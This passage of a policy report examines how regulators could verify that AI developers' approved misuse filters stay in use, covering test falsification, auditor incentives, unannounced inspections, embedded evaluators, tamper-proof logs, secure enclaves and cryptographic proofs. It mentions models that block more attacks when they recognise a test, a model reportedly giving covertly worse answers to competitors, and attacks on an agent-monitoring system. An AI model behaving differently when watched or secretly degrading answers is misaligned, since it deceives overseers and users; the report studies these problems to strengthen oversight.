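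Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests that look like test questions and 95 percent of those that look like ordinary conversation. A developer that runs the usual test and honestly reports the result will report 99 percent. Nobody at the company has cheated, and they may not know that the figure overstates how often the model refuses in ordinary conversation. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

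With a deposited copy of the approved system, a regulator could separate the two problems:

- Inspectors send the same attacks to the copy and, from ordinary accounts, to the public service. If the public service blocks fewer, the developer is probably running something other than what it submitted.
- Inspectors then compare two sets of attacks on the copy, one that looks like a test and one based on real conversations. If the copy blocks fewer of the realistic attacks, the system is responding to signs of a test.

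The second result wouldn't fully clear the developer, which could have trained the model to behave well in tests. Inspectors would need the training records to rule that out. If they find no such training, it makes more sense to rely on the lower score than to punish the developer for reporting the higher one.

### Designing a test that firms can falsify

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask which test a regulator should choose if a firm can secretly alter what the test measures. Their main example is car emissions. The firm knows the test and wants approval regardless of its true quality. Falsifying costs the firm money, and the cost rises with the size of the falsification.

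Suppose a safeguard's true quality runs from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to approve any safeguard at 50 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and each point of falsification costs 0.04. If the pass mark is 50, a developer whose safeguard is at 40 would spend 0.4 to make it look like a 50, since approval is worth more than that.

The best test in this example has a pass mark of 75. Inflating a score from 50 to 75 costs 1, so no developer below 50 can gain by cheating. A developer at 60 deserves approval but scores below the pass mark, so it pays 0.6 to raise its score to 75. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it leads the regulator to the right decision.

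More generally, a developer with true quality s that doesn't falsify gets approval with probability

max(p − γc(ŝ|s), 0)

if it is below the pass mark ŝ. Here p is the chance of approval at or above the mark, and γc(ŝ|s) is the cost of making s look like ŝ. The formula leaves such a developer no better off cheating than being honest, as long as the cost is no more than p.

If falsifying costs less, the regulator can't get every decision right. At 0.015 a point, a developer just below 50 can reach even a pass mark of 100 for about 0.75. The test has to approve the developer's honest result about one time in four to remove the developer's reason to cheat. If falsifying costs even less, the best test also rejects some good safeguards. If it costs nothing, the regulator learns nothing useful unless it can detect the falsification.

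No regulator should knowingly approve a quarter of nearly adequate filters against nerve agents. The more practical lesson is to make falsification difficult and set the pass mark above the protection needed. A real developer can also reach the higher mark by improving its filter, a benefit the model omits because it holds filter quality fixed.

The higher pass mark disadvantages a small developer whose filter is good enough but which can't afford to inflate its score. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that tests designed to give firms no reason to falsify their results spare them this burden and put them on a more equal footing.

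Perez-Richet and Skreta show that falsifying is less worthwhile for firms when a regulator can see how much they have falsified and discount their results accordingly. A large gap between an AI filter's scores on old and new attacks could justify such a discount.

### Secret tests that change

The firm in this model knows the test, so the result doesn't directly apply to secret tests. But secrecy should make falsification more expensive. A developer that doesn't know which attacks the test will use has to prepare for all of them, and the cheapest way to do that may be to build a better filter.

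Attacks don't stay secret once inspectors use them, because every request to the public service passes through the developer's computers. A company can collect test material from Chatbot Arena in the same way, and can do so faster by running more versions of a model. Singh and colleagues raised their share of the Arena's questions from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by running three versions instead of one.

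Inspectors could run most of their secret attacks on the deposited copy, using computers the developer can't access, and send only a small share to the public service. They should assume that the developer knows any attack they send there. The pass mark and the kinds of attack can still be public, so developers know what their filters have to stop.

Inspectors should also run each year's new attacks on last year's copy, to tell a harder test from a weaker filter.

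### Reputation, competitors and whistleblowers

A developer that games its tests also risks getting caught by someone other than the regulator, and reputational pressure can work very quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it stated on page 13 of the technical documentation that the model would give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at building competing frontier models, without telling the user. According to Understanding AI, the backlash was so intense that Anthropic dropped the secrecy the next evening and said it would openly pass such requests to a weaker model.

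But Anthropic had published the plan itself, and the people who objected would have gotten worse answers under it. A developer that quietly loosened a filter against biological weapons would not announce the change, and its customers would have less reason to object because the filter would block fewer of their requests.

Competitors have stronger reasons to look for faults. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and many of the researchers who exposed Chatbot Arena's private testing worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited. They believe their questions in November 2024 helped prompt the Arena to publish its testing policy the following month. But they still saw unequal treatment after that, and had to analyse data on two million comparisons to document it. Competitors may exaggerate what they find, so a regulator should reproduce their results before acting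 on them. They can also test only the products they can access, which usually excludes a rival's internal models.

Employees can see those models, the discarded test results and the filter's settings. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for AI whistleblowers before any approval system begins. That seems worth doing, but Volkswagen's deception lasted more than six years, so a regulator shouldn't count on somebody coming forward in time.

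## Who inspects, who pays them and when they come

Someone outside the company has to carry out many of the checks that would expose gaming. A regulator has to decide who picks and pays these inspectors, whether they give notice before visiting, and how much of the company they can see. The best evidence on pay comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to send the pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory hires and pays. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reporting, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some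 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 factories, picked about half at random, and changed four things for that half over two years:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
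2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced these back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

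The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the colleges took readings at some of those factories too. The hired auditors had reported that 7 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were also just under the limit, with 73 percent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the hired auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

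The new arrangement made such false readings about 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times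 the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all their changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped too. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. About 30 percent of factories under the new arrangement still filed no report, so an AI regulator should treat a missing report as a failed test.

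An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging developers a levy, using it to pay inspectors, and assigning the inspectors at random. If six developers were each inspected three times a year, back-checking 20 percent of inspections would mean fewer than four back-checks a year, so the regulator might as well repeat part of every inspection. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as inspectors of AI companies would.

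Back-checks should be easier for an AI filter than for a factory in one respect, because a second team can test an exact stored copy of the filter, while a factory's emissions can change in ten days. However, two honest teams can take very different amounts of time to find a jailbreak, so the second team should repeat a fixed set of attacks and check how the first team graded the answers.

### Inspections with and without warning

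Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, so they could run their pollution controls for the day. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used advance notice to hide that it filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body of the kind that certifies high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, was responsible for checking PIP's quality system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. PIP's staff removed the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

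Surprise visits would have made it harder for PIP, a French breast implant maker, to hide the industrial silicone it was using. Checking its purchases against its production could also have exposed the fraud, even on an announced visit. EU law now requires notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices, to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years. That would be far too rare for an AI filter, which a developer can alter in minutes. In theoretical models of random inspection, surprise visits also work better for safeguards that change quickly.

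The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without notice for about a week every 18 to 36 months. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used records of 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals to compare patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 percent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks, a difference of about one death for every 550 patients.

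The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. After adjustment for other factors, the drop was 0.38 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, which makes it less likely that they turned people away to look better. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers don't know what staff did differently.

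If the effect is real, the inspectors saw these hospitals in a better week than usual, even though nobody had warned the staff. An inspector visiting an AI developer's office would have the same problem, because engineers could tighten the filter before the first test. Inspectors can avoid alerting the developer by sending test attacks from ordinary customer accounts throughout the year. An unannounced office visit is more useful for collecting records of the filter's settings in earlier months.

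### What inspectors can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of AI often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

A visitor can test the system the company presents and ask about anything that looks odd. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time helps inspectors. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and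 a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A records auditor can check months when no inspector visited, and could find in the logs that a developer raised the filter's cutoff in May or released a version without a test. But the auditor depends on what the company recorded and handed over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public, such as an internal survey of how staff use the company's models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

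A resident inspector works at the company every day and can learn things that nobody records, such as an engineer's worry that her team is rushing a release. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, explained why talking to staff is useful: "They tell you what you're missing." But resident inspectors don't always prevent serious damage. The American nuclear regulator had them at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid was eating through the reactor lid.

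Resident inspectors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell an inspector less. A deployment permission could forbid the developer from punishing staff for answering an inspector's questions.

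### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its filters on or off, and the company's written statements | Some mistakes |
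| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some of the model's inner workings, logs, computing records, full safety cases, and staff in several departments | More mistakes, but not reliably fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of every model, and anything else that concerns them | Subtle errors and some deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Any major deception |

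Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and say that the top two levels aren't feasible yet. This is a serious problem for upkeep conditions, because a developer that could lose its permission has a reason to deceive inspectors, and the two levels available now are weak against deception.

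Inspection is easier when a permission depends on only one filter, because inspectors can count how many attacks get through without understanding the whole company. But Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only a company's most visible product, so the audit should cover every version that is supposed to use the filter.

They also want audit findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. If a developer replaced its classifier, for example, an audit result that assumed the old one would no longer count. A regulator could write this expiry rule into the permission.

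Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and could get more work if companies adopted it. They also know better than most people how hard these evaluations are. Under the proposal, a nonprofit body with government-approved standards would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

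### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined information. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

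Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison flatters Anthropic, because bank examiners work for the government and banks have to accept them, whereas METR is there with Anthropic's agreement.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture is also an evaluator, and Anthropic pays it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already have a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies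 they assess. The Gujarat results support their objection, since Accenture could lose both its fee and the wider partnership.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it is offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.

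*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Such disclosure is better than a secret veto, though an employee's warning about a weak filter could still stay out of the report.

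Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but says they fall short of Altman's promise, and given these restrictions he is clearly right.

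When a permission depends on upkeep, what the inspectors examine matters even more. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. By its description, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether the misuse filters on its public products still work. At Anthropic, METR's team can examine the safeguards more freely, but it has no access to customer data, so it can't sample the real conversations that the filters handled.

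### Government testers and private regulators

Government institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States don't need a developer's money. But they have largely relied on developers' cooperation, and that can affect which results anyone sees. Under an early American scheme, described in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could have a private company test their models and then choose whether to share the results with CAISI's predecessor, so they could withhold bad ones. If a permission depends on a test, the tester should send every result to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

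Clark and Hadfield propose a market of private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and license companies or nonprofits to work out how to achieve and check it. Each developer would have to buy this service from a licensed regulator. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments move too slowly and have too little money to keep up with AI, while a market could attract both funding and talent.

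They acknowledge that companies could capture the private regulators that oversee them, and discuss how credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis. They find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices, although PIP passed inspections by a private certifier.

The main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own regulators, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors also needed a government certificate and could lose it, but many still reported false readings. A licence encourages honesty only if someone repeats the measurements and finds the false results. The government could let a developer choose which private regulator designs its safety rules, but assign a different organisation to test the safeguards.

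The table compares the arrangements.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who may publish | Access to the live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the AAL proposal | Not settled, though Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the developer | Auditor and developer can publish a summary or redacted report | From AAL-2, checks that the public model matches the audited one |
| METR at Anthropic | METR itself, if it follows Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | METR, with narrow redactions | Internal systems, but no customer data |
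| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio itself, under the same plan | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | None needed for its review of a written report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI's assessors | No general funding rule | Apollo, with redactions and limits on what employees say. Terms differ for the others | Selected internal systems, with a focus on training and internal use |
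| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, though developers also announce results | Ordinary customer access, and more by agreement |
| Licensed private regulators (proposal) | Developer | Depends on the government's rules | Depends on the government's rules |

### Capture, scarce experts and leaked secrets

An inspector may start to see things the developer's way, especially if she hopes to work there. The field is small, and people often move between employers within it. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, one of the publication's writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit organisations in either direction. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and standard contracts that stop developers from choosing auditors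 for their leniency. The rules for assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

A resident inspector who has eaten lunch with the filter team every day for a year may go easy on them, and waiting periods don't help much with that. The regulator could rotate residents and have them collect evidence, while a separate team that has never met the developer's staff decides whether the filter passed.

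Random assignment and rotation both need a supply of qualified inspectors, and there may not be enough. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That seems likely if the team must judge the whole company, but six people could do a lot if they only had to test one filter and read its change log.

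Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for subjects such as biology, and that the field set up an accreditation programme. AI agents can help read logs, but the Hugging Face investigators found that the agents' output often lacked important details or was wrong. People should therefore check a random sample of what the agents read, including files the agents marked as harmless.

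Developers have reason to worry about leaks. An inspector's notes on a filter's weak points would be very useful to an attacker, and competitors would like to know how a company trains its models. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

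Inspectors can reduce the risk of leaking a developer's confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic checks on new logins, security alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the developer's office and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report could go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for the public.

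The result of an upkeep test contains few secrets. An inspector can announce that 12 of 3,000 attacks got through a filter, and that the limit was three, without revealing which 12 worked or how the filter operates. A regulator can therefore let developers redact technical details but not the score.

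## Technical proof that the tested safeguard is the one in use

An inspector's score applies only to the copy of the filter she tested. Customers use a service spread over thousands of computers, where the developer may have installed a newer version, changed the cutoff or left one route unfiltered. The tested filter and the one in use can also differ by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check AI services, describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept models from choosing their most likely next words, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A filter that blocked too little could go unnoticed for even longer.

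Four methods can connect the test to the service.

| Method | What the regulator needs | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests from ordinary accounts | Accounts the developer can't recognise, and a copy of the approved filter | The service treated these requests as the approved filter would | All other requests | Usable now |
| Logs with random replay | A daily fingerprint of the log, and a copy of the filter | The sampled records match the approved filter | Requests missing from the log | Researchers have tested the parts separately |
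| Attestation by secure hardware | The approved filter's fingerprint, and trust in the hardware | The approved filter handled this response | Attacks on the hardware | Prototypes |
| Cryptographic proofs | A public commitment to the filter | The committed filter produced this verdict | Whether the service obeyed the verdict | Research systems, at 40 or more times the cost of running the model |

### Test requests from ordinary accounts

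Inspectors can check which filter is running without using up secret attacks. They can find harmless requests that their copy of the approved filter scores just above the cutoff, such as oddly worded questions about pesticides, and send them from customer accounts. That filter would block them all. If inspectors send 200 and the service answers 60, the developer has either moved the cutoff or installed a different filter.

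A few mismatches wouldn't prove that the safeguards differ, because the same AI system can give slightly different results depending on the hardware and how busy it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received one prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers. A filter's score should vary much less than a long text, but a request right at the cutoff could be blocked on one run and allowed on the next. Inspectors should first measure how often their own copy gives different results for the same request.

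Testing the filter through customer accounts costs little more than a subscription. But it covers only the accounts and hours that inspectors try, so a developer that had exempted one large customer from the filter would still pass.

### Logs that the developer can't rewrite

A log can cover every customer if the developer can't edit it afterwards. This relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, often called its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A check would work like this:

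1. For each request, the service records the text, the filter's version and score, and what the customer received.
2. At the end of the day, it computes a fingerprint of every record, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. It sends that one to the regulator.
3. The regulator picks records at random.
4. The developer hands them over, with the other fingerprints needed to show that each record belonged to that day's log. For a billion records, each one needs only 30.
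5. The regulator reruns the requests on its copy of the filter and compares the scores.

The regulator must choose the sample after it receives the day's fingerprint, and the developer must not be able to predict or influence the choice. Suppose a fifth of the records came from a cheaper filter and the regulator checks 20. A random sample would miss all the records from the cheaper filter about 1 percent of the time. If the log determined the sample, the developer could alter a trivial detail, see which records came up, and try again. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports that each such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a similar scheme with a small model. At that speed, the developer would need about one second to find a sample that missed every record from the cheaper filter. The regulator should also accept only one fingerprint a day, because otherwise the developer could submit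 several and keep the one with the most favorable sample.

Keeping such records can take little computing and storage. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports that committing to a record of a model's internal activity added an overhead of 18.5 percent for single requests, but at most 2.1 percent when the service handled 32 together. Each request added 224 bytes, or 224 gigabytes for a billion requests. A log of filter scores should need even less computing, since the service has already calculated the scores.

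Inspectors can also check the model itself by regenerating the chatbot's answers, which matters because much of its protection comes from training it to refuse. Chatbots choose words partly at random, but an inspector who knows the seed, the number that determines the random choices, should get almost the same text. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) matched, and that about 300 tokens were enough to detect a heavily compressed model. The service did no extra computing, but the inspector needed a copy of the model.

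The biggest weakness is that a request might never enter the log. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a paper on recording the actions of AI agents, identifies a complete log as its strongest assumption about deployment. It proposes giving only one component the credentials needed to act. In a chatbot service, the component that writes the log could be the only one able to send answers to customers.

Inspectors can look for gaps by searching the log for their own test requests. If the log omits 1 percent of traffic at random, inspectors who send 300 test requests have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They also know which requests were answered, so they would notice if the log recorded one of those as blocked.

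Replay may let someone outside the company read customers' conversations. To protect privacy, a sealed computer could do the comparison and report only the number of mismatches. But if a developer keeps no conversations for some business customers, inspectors have nothing to replay for those customers.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some computers have a sealed area, called an enclave, that even their operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads into the enclave, the hardware computes the software's fingerprint and uses a protected key to sign a statement containing that fingerprint. This signed statement, called an attestation, is technical proof that particular software ran on particular hardware.

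*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link a safety test to the service that customers reach. The auditor and the developer first check that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then submits its model and the auditor submits the tests, both encrypted so that neither party sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, along with fingerprints of the model and the tests. Later, a customer's request goes to an enclave that loads only a model whose fingerprint matches the log. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the model, the request and the test score.

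Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The enclave only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from not using a graphics chip. They think graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

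A developer could save money by putting only the filter in an enclave. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system like this for AI agents. A program in the enclave applied a published filter and signed a fingerprint of each request and response. On average this took 34 percent longer than running without an enclave. Signing added a tenth of a second, and users could check the signature in 5 milliseconds. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much, but that was only 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. When the researchers changed a line of the filter's code, the check detected the change in all ten trials.

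However, the program sent messages over the internet to an outside service, where a model called Llama Guard 3 judged whether they were safe. The attestation proved that the program had requested a verdict, but users still had to trust the service to run the right model. A regulator should require the model's weights to be inside the enclave too.

Attestation also replaces trust in the developer with trust in whoever makes and runs the secure hardware, which was Amazon in both prototypes. A developer that owns its computers has plenty of time to attack them physically, and security researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance and privacy protection among the problems that still need research.

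*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that countries can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that the rules might cover secret military uses. A national regulator checking a commercial chatbot has an easier job because it can send someone to inspect the machines.

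### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show which filter was used without relying on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the filter's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It can then compute a proof that a filter with those weights produced a particular verdict on a particular request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights beyond the fact that they produced that verdict.

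In 2024 this was practical only for fairly small models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that could audit a simple recommendation system for as little as $10 and an image classifier for $108. The method kept the weights and training data secret but revealed the model's architecture.

Two years later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a language model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and this one cost about 6.4 cents. At that price, proving 100 million requests a day would cost $6.4 million, but proving a random 10,000 of them would cost $640. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for audits on demand, sampling for heavy traffic, and secure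 hardware where people are willing to trust it.

Solberg's system has two drawbacks for a secret filter. It isn't zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights. It also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the altered model's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to test the altered model, and the developer would have to use that same model for customers.

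Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but each proof normally checks only one token. That could be enough for a filter that outputs a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

Checking only part of the computation takes less computing but gives weaker evidence. Lim and Yong took 21 minutes to prove 5 of the 163 parts of one run of a 70-billion-parameter model. If one of the parts open to random selection had been false, the check would have had less than a 2 percent chance of including it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also check random samples, and argue that this suits companies that face repeated checks and a penalty if caught. Companies would face both under an upkeep condition.

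*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a system that randomly checks the calculations a service actually performs, so the developer needn't alter its model. But the default settings tolerate faults in just under half of the computation, which is far too lenient for a filter. The system also leaves out separate classifiers unless the developer commits to each one, so a customer could hold a valid proof about a chatbot whose filter the developer had switched off.

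A regulator that holds a copy of the filter rarely needs a cryptographic proof, because it can rerun a request for about a fortieth of the cost of a proof. Proofs are more useful to customers, foreign governments and others who will never get a copy.

### An overnight update

Suppose a regulator has approved a filter and holds its fingerprint. The fingerprint has to cover the filter's weights, its cutoff and the code that connects it to the chatbot. If it left out the cutoff, the developer could loosen the filter without changing the fingerprint. The fingerprint isn't secret, so a service could attach it to every response while running something else. An enclave therefore has to measure the filter it has loaded and sign each response, including refusals.

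Any repair to a filter changes its fingerprint, but the new fingerprint doesn't show whether the filter has become stricter or looser. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak at 11 p.m. and the developer needs approval before repairing the filter, the jailbreak keeps working until officials arrive in the morning. But the developer can pass off a weakening as a repair if the regulator allows any emergency change.

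The regulator could instead let the developer add a filter in an emergency but not replace an existing one. The developer would leave filter A running and add a second filter, P, to catch the new jailbreak. The service would give an answer only if both filters allow it. As long as filter A still sees the original request and answer, the pair blocks everything that A blocked alone.

1. At 1 a.m. the developer sends the regulator P's fingerprint, a copy of P and a short explanation. The regulator's computer issues a receipt automatically.
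2. At 1:05 the service starts using both filters, and its responses carry both fingerprints.
3. In the morning, inspectors test whether P stops variations of the jailbreak and how many harmless requests it blocks.
4. P stays in place until the regulator approves a permanent repair. The developer has a reason to submit one quickly, because a hastily written filter will probably annoy customers.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer also raises filter A's cutoff to make up for the customers P wrongly blocks. The fingerprint changes from A to B, and the regulator has neither approved B nor issued a receipt for it. Inspectors who send a test request every ten minutes would notice by about 2:10. If the engineer changed only one computer in 20, the inspectors would need about 59 requests, or ten hours, for a 95 percent chance of reaching it. A program that reads every fingerprint in the log as it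 arrives could raise the alarm much sooner. It should also report any response without a signature.

A developer could also switch back to last year's filter, which was approved but may have known holes. The regulator therefore needs to cancel old fingerprints when it approves new ones. The certificates that Saparning proposes would make this possible, because the authority would publish every revocation. The approval should also cover the chatbot's fingerprint, so that a new model requires a new test of the filter.

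### A genuine filter can still fail

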